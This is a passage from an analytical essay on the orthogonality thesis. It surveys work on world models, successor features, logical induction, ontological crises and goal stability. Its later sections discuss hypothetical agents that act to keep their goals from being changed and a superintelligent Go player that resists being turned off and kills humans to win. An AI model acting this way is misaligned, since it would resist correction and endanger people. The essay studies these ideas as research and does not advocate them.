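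Millidge describes this as amortising planning, which means doing most of the computation once, during training, and using the result for many later decisions. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while an amortised policy takes a million units to train and 1 unit per decision afterwards. Over a million decisions in pursuit of one goal, planning uses a billion units and the policy about two million. If the goal changes every hundred decisions and each change requires new training, planning uses 100,000 units per goal and the policy just over a million, about ten times as many.

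Many systems combine the two, as AlphaZero does with its tree search and trained network. If its goal changed to losing as quickly as possible, its model of the rules would still be correct, but the network's outputs would be badly wrong. Millidge sees full separation as one end of a range of designs, with human minds and powerful neural networks between the extremes. He doesn't regard full separation as an ideal.

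He calls this trade-off a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. This is the weakest part of his case, because the theorem has little bearing on real problems. But his argument about computation doesn't depend on the theorem, and it explains well why engineers amortise.

A final goal also differs from the rewards in these examples because it may last as long as the agent does. An agent that wants only paperclips loses nothing, by its own standards, from being unable to want needles. The burden of changing its goal falls on whoever wants to change it.

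### Successor features

Some methods make it possible to change the reward without either planning from the beginning or relearning everything. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens. In the warehouse, the features are the numbers of boxes of paperclips and needles:

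reward = w₁ × paperclips + w₂ × needles.

The weights w₁ and w₂ represent the goal. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, only paperclips count, and if the values are swapped, only needles count. Barreto and colleagues compare this with an animal that values food or water more depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty, and with a factory whose products stay the same while their prices change.

Instead of one number for each action, the robot learns the total of each feature that it can expect after that action if it then follows a particular policy. These totals are called successor features. To find the value of an action under that policy, the robot multiplies the totals by the weights:

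Q = w₁ × total paperclips + w₂ × total needles.

Suppose the robot learned its totals when only paperclips counted. Its policy was then to empty shelf A whenever it was in the left aisle and shelf C whenever it was in the right, which gives these totals at the entrance:

| Action | Total paperclips | Total needles | Q with weights 1 and 0 | Q with weights 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
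| Turn right | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

When the weights change to 0 and 1, the robot recalculates and turns right. Its stored totals there are 6 and 3 for shelf C, and 1 and 4 for shelf D, so it empties shelf D. It gets four boxes of needles without further learning, whereas its old policy would have brought none.

But it could have had eight boxes of needles. The robot has stored the fact that emptying shelf B brings eight. It doesn't use this at the entrance, because its totals for turning left assume that it will then empty shelf A, as it did when its goal was paperclips. Successor features predict what will happen if the agent keeps following an old policy, and the best policy for the new goal may be different.

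Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing totals for several policies. For each action, the robot uses the highest value that any of the stored policies gives. If it had once learned to fetch needles, it would also have totals of 0 and 8 for turning left and 1 and 4 for turning right. Turning left would then have a value of 8, and the robot would go to shelf B. Apart from errors in the estimates, the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones. They also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy:

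shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ × d + ε).

Here d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has learned the best policy, φ is the largest size that the features can have in one step, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The factor γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The guarantee is strong only for goals close to ones the agent already knows. If γ is 0.9, φ is 10 and the estimates are perfect, the limit is 2 when the weights differ by 0.01. For the change from paperclips to needles, d is √2 and the limit is about 283, which is too high to be useful here.

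The method did well in two simulations. In the first, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in four connected rooms, and the values of the objects changed 250 times. Its average reward was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method got about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In the second, a robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions. As it practised reaching one target, it also got better at reaching the others, including the 8 it never trained on.

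An agent can store more policies, but the number it might need grows quickly with the number of features. With ten settings for each weight, two features give 100 combinations and ten features give ten billion. A goal may also depend on something that isn't among the features, such as how much noise the robot makes. A designer can add noise as a feature, but the robot then has to learn the totals for it. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the features can't express the new reward exactly, which helps when the mismatch is small. But an agent that has learned nothing about noise can't be expected to minimise it.

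### World models that serve only one goal

Keeping a world model doesn't guarantee that an agent can pursue other goals, because the model may contain only what one goal requires. Millidge gives the example of the original deep Q-learning systems, which replaced the table of Q values with a neural network and trained it only on rewards.

Suppose such a network looks at pictures of shelves when only paperclips bring reward. Its early layers turn each picture x into a shorter list of numbers, e(x), and its last layers turn that list into a value. Training reduces errors in the value and nothing else. A shelf full of needles and an empty shelf both have a value of 0, so the network can give them the same list without making any error. If it does, then for any later calculation h,

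h(e(needles)) = h(e(empty)).

A designer who replaced the last layers with a needle counter would therefore get the same count for both shelves. The designer would have to retrain the early layers on pictures.

Training on one reward permits this loss but doesn't ensure it. A network with spare capacity may pass on information it doesn't use. But in a small network, using capacity to represent needles makes predictions about paperclips worse, so training will tend to remove the representation of needles.

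Developers can avoid the problem by training a model to predict much more than reward, such as the next camera image or the next word of a text. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggests that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, can pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data. That covers most goals a person might have, though not every possible goal. The suggestion fits Millidge's argument, because these models have to learn a vast amount that is irrelevant to any one use. Even a general model leaves most things out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a world model as capturing only selected properties that matter for its purpose.

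### Different agents for different goals

Several commenters replied that Millidge had misread the orthogonality thesis. In effect, they said he had argued against the interchangeable version, not the existence version. Every goal could have some algorithm that pursues it well, even if no single algorithm works for all goals. Millidge accepted that he needed a better name for his subject and suggested "well-factoredness".

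Another commenter agreed with most of his argument but denied that it was about the thesis. The commenter compared two agents with equal computing power, one that wanted paperclips and one that wanted to discover large primes, and expected the first to end up knowing more about metallurgy and the second more about prime numbers. This knowledge is part of their world models, so even their world models would depend on their goals. Yet both agents could exist and be highly intelligent, which is all the existence version of the thesis requires.

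This kind of specialisation also fits the no-extra-cost version, since people who made paperclips for money would study metallurgy too. By Millidge's argument, the dedicated agent may even have an advantage, because it never needs to prepare for any other goal.

Millidge's argument is stronger against the idea that people will first build a general intelligence and then choose a goal for it. Armstrong's oracle, which answers questions for an AI with any goal, is an example of such an intelligence. To serve a paperclip maximiser and a discoverer of primes equally well, it would need knowledge of both metallurgy and number theory, plus whatever every other goal might require. Such an oracle may be possible, but Millidge gives a good reason to think that an AI built for one purpose would usually take fewer resources to build.

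### What an agent must contain to serve many goals

An agent that can pursue many goals may have to contain an accurate world model, even if nobody gave it one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple kind of environment by showing that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from what the agent does when given different goals.

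Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probability p that an action in one state leads to another never changes.

The agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such series. For example, a robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

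The agent must also be fairly competent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that for any n above 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every p whose error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

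The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices, which work like bets. Suppose a machine jams with probability p each time a robot starts it. The robot's goal is either to press the red button and then start the machine 100 times with at most k jams, or to press the blue button and then start it 100 times with more than k jams. The robot can't prevent jams, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely result. If a perfect robot presses blue when k is 29 and red when k is 30, the machine must be about equally likely to jam more or fewer than 30 times, so p is close to 0.3. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are nearly equal, which makes the estimate of p less precise.

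Pressing the button is one sub-goal, and each of the 100 attempts adds two, one for starting the machine and one for the result, so this goal has a depth of 201. If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.048. For an agent that can handle a depth of 20,001, the limit is about 0.0048. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the limit at that depth is about 0.014. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails.

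Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error of the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect consistency, but the environment was far simpler than a warehouse or a country.

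### Randomness, hidden information and short-sighted agents

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, and it doesn't have to see the whole state of its environment. If a random agent does see the whole state, δ has to be below ½, because otherwise its choices might reveal nothing about p. In the betting example, a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would win half the time whatever the value of p, which is always at least half the best possible chance of success. With a depth of 201, p at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07 for a random agent and 0.048 for one that doesn't use randomness.

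However, Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved by the next state, even a perfect agent's choices put no useful limit on any p. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers to open a door and always pulls the first. This may show that the first lever is at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals are longer, because a longer goal can depend on how many attempts succeed, as the goal with 100 attempts does.

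### Many tasks and one final goal

In the theorem, a "goal" is a task the agent is given, which may not be its final goal. A robot could repair machines, find engineers and bet on jams, all because it wanted to make more paperclips. The theorem therefore restricts agents according to the range of tasks they can do, whatever their final goals are.

The restriction is on what an agent's policy must contain, not on which family of algorithms produces it. It rules out the Q-learning robot as an agent for many goals, because the robot's six numbers contain too little information about the warehouse, but it allows a large neural network trained by a model-free method if the network has absorbed the information they lack in some form. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, but say their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. "Contain"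 is therefore more careful than "need", the word used in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025).

The theorem doesn't establish what an agent must contain to achieve a single goal, which is sometimes very little. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees by turning the heating on below that temperature and off above it, without predicting how fast the room will warm up. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. Richens and colleagues explain that a theorem Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must choose its actions without randomness. It doesn't prove that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system, though people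 often cite it as proof of this.

An ambitious final goal is more demanding, because even calculating the decimals of pi involves many different tasks. If an agent can reliably complete long series of such tasks, something like the theorem probably applies, and the agent will contain much of the information that an agent with another goal would want. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use an accurate world model to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience. So an intelligent agent with one narrow final goal may already have taken on much of the burden that Millidge describes, because it needed to be flexible about its tasks.

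That information would still have gaps where the agent's own goal never required precision. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, the estimate of an agent with a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1 can be off by up to about 0.0033, more than three times the true probability. The agent need not know whether the accident happens never, once or four times in a thousand. This may hardly matter if its goal is to calculate pi, but if it were given the new goal of protecting people from that accident, it would have to learn the probability first.

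## Whether greater intelligence changes an agent's goals

An agent that becomes more intelligent learns new facts, corrects mistakes in its reasoning and may replace its whole picture of the world. If these improvements also change what it ultimately wants, intelligence and goals are not independent, even if an agent could start with any goal. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, defended a view of this kind in 2024 and called it the obliqueness thesis. On this view, as agents become more intelligent, their goals tend to change, but the agents don't all end up with the same goal.

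The name continues the geometrical metaphor, with an oblique angle lying between two extremes. If intelligence and goals were orthogonal, either could change without the other changing. At the opposite extreme, all agents would come to want the same thing as they became more intelligent, as the philosopher Nick Land has suggested. Taylor rejects this too, partly because theories of ideal rationality leave the utility function open and a paperclip maximiser seems coherent. Her rough guess is that the angle is 3 degrees from full convergence, and one reader guessed 60 degrees, but she admits that she doesn't know what the angle would measure.

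Taylor mainly argues against the no-extra-difficulty version of the orthogonality thesis, but she thinks some of her arguments also cast doubt on the existence version. That version is harder to argue against, because it could be true even if most agents' goals changed.

### Inconsistent preferences

Real agents lack the computing power to be ideal expected-utility maximisers in a complicated world, so they make many choices using habits or rules of thumb that can conflict. Suppose an agent that trades in office supplies has the circular preferences mentioned earlier, for paperclips over needles, needles over staples and staples over paperclips, and will pay a penny for any exchange it prefers. If it starts with staples, someone can trade it needles for the staples, then paperclips for the needles, then staples for the paperclips, charging a penny each time. The agent then has its staples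 back but has lost three pennies, and the other party can repeat the cycle.

Taylor argues that highly intelligent agents will tend to get rid of preferences like these. The trading agent can do so by reversing any one of the three. Paperclips become its favourite if it reverses its preference for staples over paperclips, needles if it reverses its preference for paperclips over needles, and staples if it reverses its preference for needles over staples. Intelligence gives the agent a reason to change its preferences but doesn't determine which item becomes its favourite, as the obliqueness thesis predicts.

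The example only works if the agent's preferences start out inconsistent, and even an unintelligent agent can have a consistent goal. A chess program that looks one move ahead and one that looks twenty ahead can both score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The first plays badly because it can't tell which moves lead to a win. A faster computer would improve its play without changing those scores.

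A limited agent's goal is harder to identify if the agent relies on substitutes for it. A weak chess program can't search to the end of most games, so it may count a queen as worth nine pawns and try to capture pieces. If it later searches further and sacrifices its queen to win, an observer might think its goal has changed. Its designer can look at the program and see that winning was always the goal, but nobody can inspect an animal or a person so easily.

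The argument therefore counts against the likelihood version in one respect, because a highly intelligent agent is less likely than other agents to have circular preferences. It also implies that circular preferences have a disadvantage, which the no-extra-cost version would have to exclude. But it gives no reason to think that a consistent desire for paperclips would change.

### Exchanging beliefs for values

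Taylor also argues that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines before it knows whether a delivery of wire is soft or hard. It thinks soft and hard wire are equally likely and values every paperclip equally.

| Machine | Paperclips if the wire is soft | Paperclips if the wire is hard | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
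| A | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| B | 400 | 700 | 550 |

This agent chooses machine B. A second agent gives soft wire twice as much weight, so its probabilities are 2/3 for soft and 1/3 for hard. If it valued every paperclip equally, it would choose machine A, which it would expect to make about 633 paperclips, compared with 500 for B. But suppose it values paperclips only half as much when the wire is soft. Then its expected utilities are

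machine A: 2/3 × 450 + 1/3 × 100 = 333

machine B: 2/3 × 200 + 1/3 × 700 = 367,

and it also chooses B. Both totals are two thirds of the first agent's. The same would be true of any other machine, because the doubled weight and the halved utility cancel out. Testing the wire wouldn't reveal the difference either. Each agent would multiply its odds of soft wire by the same factor, and they would continue to make the same choices.

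The exchange works only if utility can depend on the state of the wire as well as the number of paperclips. The second agent gives 400 paperclips a utility of 200 if the wire is soft and 400 if it is hard. A utility function that depends only on the number of paperclips can't do this, so the exchange doesn't work for an agent with such a function unless the designer adds the state of the wire to its outcomes.

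According to Taylor, intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, it probably affects values too. She points out that one could even describe all agents as wanting the same thing, "utility", and disagreeing only about which outcomes have it. Yudkowsky's argument from being paid similarly replaces a desire for paperclips with a belief that someone will pay for them.

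This conclusion doesn't follow from the exchange alone. Intelligence improves beliefs that evidence or calculation can correct. If a paperclip maximiser "believes" that paperclips have utility, no experiment will show that it is wrong, so this belief could stay the same while all the others improved. The exchange does show that you can't always infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about inconsistent preferences, and she anticipates the reply that learning can't change some beliefs. She doubts that anyone can separate those beliefs from the rest, and her main evidence comes from the theory of logical induction.

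### How logical induction works

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a question that calculation alone could answer. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Nobody can calculate it in practice, so a sensible person gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though nothing about the digit is random. Likewise, before anyone tests a large number N for divisors, the probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10¹⁰⁰.

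Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is in fact 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the theory requires a reasoner who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, a group that included Taylor, offer a partial solution that treats probabilities as prices in a market:

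- Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%.
- A theorem prover adds sentences to a list as it proves them, day by day.
- Traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and decide what to buy and sell. They can take longer each day, but the time can grow only as fast as some fixed power of the number of days.

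A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while its possible losses stay within a limit. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one a day. Once the prover proves the sentence, the trader gains 50 cents on each new share forever. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate prices for a market of this kind. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one, and each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader has no profitable trade. The rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that such prices exist. A trader that would buy a share at 40 cents but sell at 60 must therefore do neither at some price in between.

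The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. Prices approach $1 for provable sentences and zero for disprovable ones.

Some sentences are undecidable, meaning the axioms neither prove nor disprove them. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* explains that a logical inductor still prices these, unlike a market that pays out only when someone proves a sentence. It can because traders can profit from inconsistent prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two undecidable sentences, φ and ψ, for which "φ or ψ" is provable. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5 for shares that together must be worth at least $10. The two prices must therefore rise until they add up to at least $1, but they could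 be 40 and 60 cents or 70 and 30.

### What logical induction implies about goals

Taylor expects goals to behave like the probabilities an inductor assigns to undecidable sentences. These probabilities change as the inductor reasons, because they have to become consistent with one another. They eventually settle, but different inductors may settle on different probabilities, even with unlimited time to think.

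She suggests applying this to goals by adding symbols for utility to the inductor's language. Suppose the inductor initially gives each of the trading agent's three judgements about which item is better a probability of 0.9. At most two of these judgements can be true if "better" can't be circular. A trader could sell one share of each for $2.70 in total and never pay out more than $2. The three probabilities must therefore fall until they add up to no more than 2, but this doesn't determine which falls most.

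The inductor can revise its judgements about utility only where its axioms don't settle them. If the designer adds an axiom that the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it, every question about utility becomes a question about paperclips. The inductor's estimates will still change as it gets better at predicting how many paperclips a policy will produce, but the goal stated in the axiom won't.

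Logical induction is also a theory of belief. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't a method for making decisions and that it is inefficient. Most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. An agent that used it would need another rule for turning its judgements into choices, and that rule could affect whether the agent's goal stayed the same.

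The argument is still a serious objection to the interchangeable version as a claim about all agents. An agent that works out what it values by the same process it uses for mathematics may have no separate part holding its goals that a designer could replace. Taylor reports that researchers have tried and failed to redescribe logical induction as ordinary updating from a fixed set of starting beliefs, which makes it less likely that such a part is hidden in the agent. The existence version can still rely on agents whose axioms state their goals.

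### When learning replaces the agent's ontology

An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Learning can replace this ontology, and even an axiom about paperclips would be of little use to an agent that no longer described the world in terms of paperclips. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps don't appear at all, the function has nothing to evaluate.

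De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into states in the old one and use the old utilities. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the translation of new state s is old state t, the new utility function is

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t), summed over all old states t.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model's predictions, once translated, match the other's as closely as possible. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it directly in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match after translation. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities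 approximates another, and minimises the total.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. The second column below shows the best translation his program found after searching from ten random starting points. The third column shows the resulting utilities. The fourth shows what they would be if the agent had valued the old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, from left to right.

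| New square | Translation into old squares | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if old squares are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about ½ | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The translation preserves the original goal perfectly, since the agent still wants to be at the right end. The goal in the last column changes slightly. In the old corridor, that agent was indifferent between square 2, worth 1, and an equal chance of square 1 or 3, worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1. In the new corridor, square 2 is still worth 1 but the gamble is worth about (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75, so the agent is now averse to this risk. Utilities of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 would have kept it indifferent. The method isn't designed to find these, because its criterion for choosing a translation is how well the models predict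 each other, regardless of which features of the old goal mattered.

De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. A faster version would still have the problem in the last column. Taylor points out that a new ontology would ideally only add detail to the old one, but that advances in physics have not worked this way, so any translation distorts something. One could choose the translation with the least distortion, but she suspects that how to measure distortion is itself a preference that rationality doesn't settle.

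### Paperclips and phlogiston

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, asks whether a paperclip maximiser might broaden its idea of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. In its old ontology, "holds paper together" and "is a piece of bent wire" may have been the same property, because the two always occurred together. Static electricity has only the first, so the agent has to decide whether an electric charge is a paperclip. If it decides that a charge does count, it may stop making anything out of wire.

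He also asks whether an agent could maximise phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the agent might conclude that every outcome is equally worthless. Or it might translate its goal using de Blanc's method, treat unburned fuel as rich in phlogiston, and hoard coal. Neither choice is a mistake about chemistry. Yudkowsky replied that the answer is the same for paperclips and phlogiston, and cited the case of an AI that can consider only hypotheses about classical atoms.

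Such an AI would never abandon its ontology, so its utility function would always have something to evaluate. But if the world is not made of classical atoms, the AI would need a roundabout explanation for what it sees. It might suppose that its observations come from a huge computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. It would then predict well, but if it wanted diamonds, it might look for them among the parts of the imaginary computer.

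A more practical design would use one ontology for prediction and keep a separate rule for recognising paperclips. People do something like this. A physicist who learns that a table is mostly empty space still recognises tables by their shape and use. The rule may give unclear answers in strange cases, but very few of those would arise in a paperclip factory.

Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, draws a much stronger conclusion than Taylor. He argues that if an agent can get through an ontological crisis only by letting its values change, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. This would broadly rule out a superintelligence that filled the universe with paperclips. But it is doubtful that an agent can get through such a crisis only in this way. Even de Blanc's simple program carried one goal into a new model unchanged, and an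 agent can be willing to give up any theory about the world but not its goal.

The argument from ontology is strongest against the no-extra-difficulty version. If aliens paid humans to make paperclips, the humans could ask them whether an electric charge counted as one, but an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have no one to ask. It would need a way to extend its goal to new cases, which would be easier for some goals than for others. A goal about the decimals of π would need almost no translation, while a goal about human happiness might need more than one about paperclips. The argument threatens the existence version only for goals, such as maximising phlogiston, that may have no acceptable translation.

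An agent can change its ontology without changing its goal. One test is whether the agent's ranking of the options that both ontologies can describe stays the same. The temperature goal would probably pass, because physicists still measure temperature in quantum theory and the same thermometer would still show whether the agent had succeeded. The corridor agent that became risk-averse fails the test, though only slightly. In the static electricity case, the agent has extended its goal to something new, because the old ontology gave it no ranking of electric charges to preserve.

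### Whether noticing symmetries narrows the choice of goals

Geraschenko suspects that factors other than ontology also restrict an agent's goals. Defenders of the thesis had told him that circular preferences don't count as goals, and he thinks an agent that understood symmetry would probably find that other supposed goals don't count either. He compares the argument from the huge number of possible minds to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. None does, and a theorem might likewise show that great intelligence excludes certain goals.

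He adds that the thesis may be either implausible or empty. If it covers every goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, future discoveries will probably refute it. If it covers only goals that powerful agents can have, it is true by definition. This is a fair complaint about careless statements of the thesis, but it doesn't apply to a claim about a particular goal, such as "a superintelligence could want paperclips", which is neither true by definition nor obviously false.

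Physics contains symmetries that would affect some goals. In quantum theory, all electrons are so identical that swapping two of them doesn't produce a different situation. An agent that wanted one particular electron in the left-hand box and another in the right would learn that its goal depended on a difference that doesn't exist. The goal of maximising phlogiston has a similar flaw, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

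Other symmetries put no such pressure on a goal. An agent might value a paperclip in Paris twice as much as an identical one in London. It could understand that the laws of physics are the same in both cities and still keep this preference, because the paperclips are in different places and physics doesn't rule out caring about location. The same reasoning applies to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays.

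Taylor replies, in effect, that people do change their values when they notice symmetries and dependencies of this kind. One of her examples is that many people are too averse to risk. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Many people who learn this become more willing to accept the smaller bet.

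The example shows that reasoning can change preferences, but most people want money as a means to other things, so they may only have corrected a poor strategy. People who revise a final goal after noticing an inconsistency may do so because they already care about being consistent or fair. An agent without that concern would notice the same symmetry and could use it to make better predictions. This argument gives some reason to expect intelligent humans, and agents that resemble them, to change their values as they reflect, but much less reason to expect this of a paperclip maximiser.

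### Beliefs that develop to serve goals

A more recent argument against the thesis is that goals and beliefs develop together because the same process selects both. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but animals usually don't want descendants as such. They want food, warmth and mates, and their world models represent these things, because both the desires and the representations helped their ancestors reproduce.

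Another part of the argument is that an agent can want only what its world model can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid places that are too hot or cold, but it can't want a good job, because it has no concept of a job. One reply is that the no-extra-cost version already allows for this, since a goal is hard to compute if its concepts are complex. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the limit entirely, because any agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so some concepts will be too large for it. But Armstrong already accepts an exception for goals too complex for the agent, which covers goals that involve these concepts.

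The claim about selection is a better objection to the likelihood version. An animal that can recognise hundreds of faces probably cares about its companions, because the skill and the concern were useful together. Its abilities are therefore some evidence of its goals. But this wouldn't show that making the animal more intelligent would change what it wanted, or that nobody could build a machine with the same skill and no interest in company.

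### Why an agent would protect its goal

Yudkowsky's main reply to arguments that goals will change is that agents have a reason to prevent it. In his example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and foresees that they would if he took it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likewise says that agents with most kinds of values would act to prevent any further change in them. Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that work on "tiling agents", theoretical agents that build successors with the same goals, seems to show directly that arbitrary goals can be stable.

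An agent with a reason to preserve its goal may still accept some risk of losing it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 paperclips with its present abilities. An upgrade would let it make 2,000, but has a 40% chance of replacing its goal, in which case it would make none. The expected number of paperclips with the upgrade is 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200, so it accepts. It would refuse only if the risk were above 50%. An agent that made several such choices could easily lose its original goal, even though each choice was the best by the standards it had at the time.

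The paperclip maximiser would look for a safer upgrade, and a more intelligent agent would be better at finding one. Intelligence can therefore make goals either more or less stable. But an agent can only guard its goals against changes it can foresee. Gandhi knows what the pill does, whereas an agent that studies physics doesn't know in advance which of its concepts will turn out to be confused. It can't avoid all such discoveries without giving up much of science, which would usually make it worse at achieving its goal.

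Protecting a goal is also harder when the goal has become unclear. Gandhi can judge the pill by his present values because they apply to murder. The paperclip maximiser can't use its present utility function to decide whether electric charges count as paperclips, because the function doesn't assign them a value. It could prefer the interpretation that leads to the most bent wire, but that would already assume that wire was what mattered.

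A designer can deal with some of these cases before turning the agent on. De Blanc suggests that the programmer define utilities in one ontology and have a program translate them into all the others the agent might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete utility function and a reason to protect it. However, this works only for ontologies on the programmer's list, and a scientific discovery may lead to one that nobody had thought of.

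## Whether reflection or competition rules out some goals

An agent that can protect its goal may come to think the goal isn't worth protecting. Or it may keep its goal but lose to rivals whose goals help them compete. Either way, the most intelligent agents might end up with a much narrower range of goals than agents could start with.

### Whether the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

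Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict superintelligence mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

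They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and then stop, and a being that outdoes people at virtually everything should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger looks doubtful. A program that only finds good chess moves has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that its play depended on things like its electricity supply.

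Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI able to take a wider view, as the general does, should also be able to ask whether its own goal matters.

They illustrate the point with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. According to the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning," but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They see no reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

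A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of the paper, tried to explain why an agent might reject a consideration it understands. Suppose you knew that everyone you loved was in a secret prison, that you were living in a simulation full of unconscious characters, and that the prisoners would go free only if white won a certain game of Go. You would bribe the character playing black and try to stay alive until the game ended. You could understand the suggestion that some things matter more than Go, but you would reject it because of what you want, not because you were unable to think about it.

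Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, the resource-limited version of AIXI, as a counterexample. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, which is true but supports the objection, because Müller and Cannon doubt that any intelligence can be general enough to be dangerous without reflecting on its goals. AIXI-tl seems to be such an intelligence in theory, since it considers every environment that a short enough program can describe but never evaluates its goal. It is poor evidence about practical systems, which will probably be more like people in this respect.

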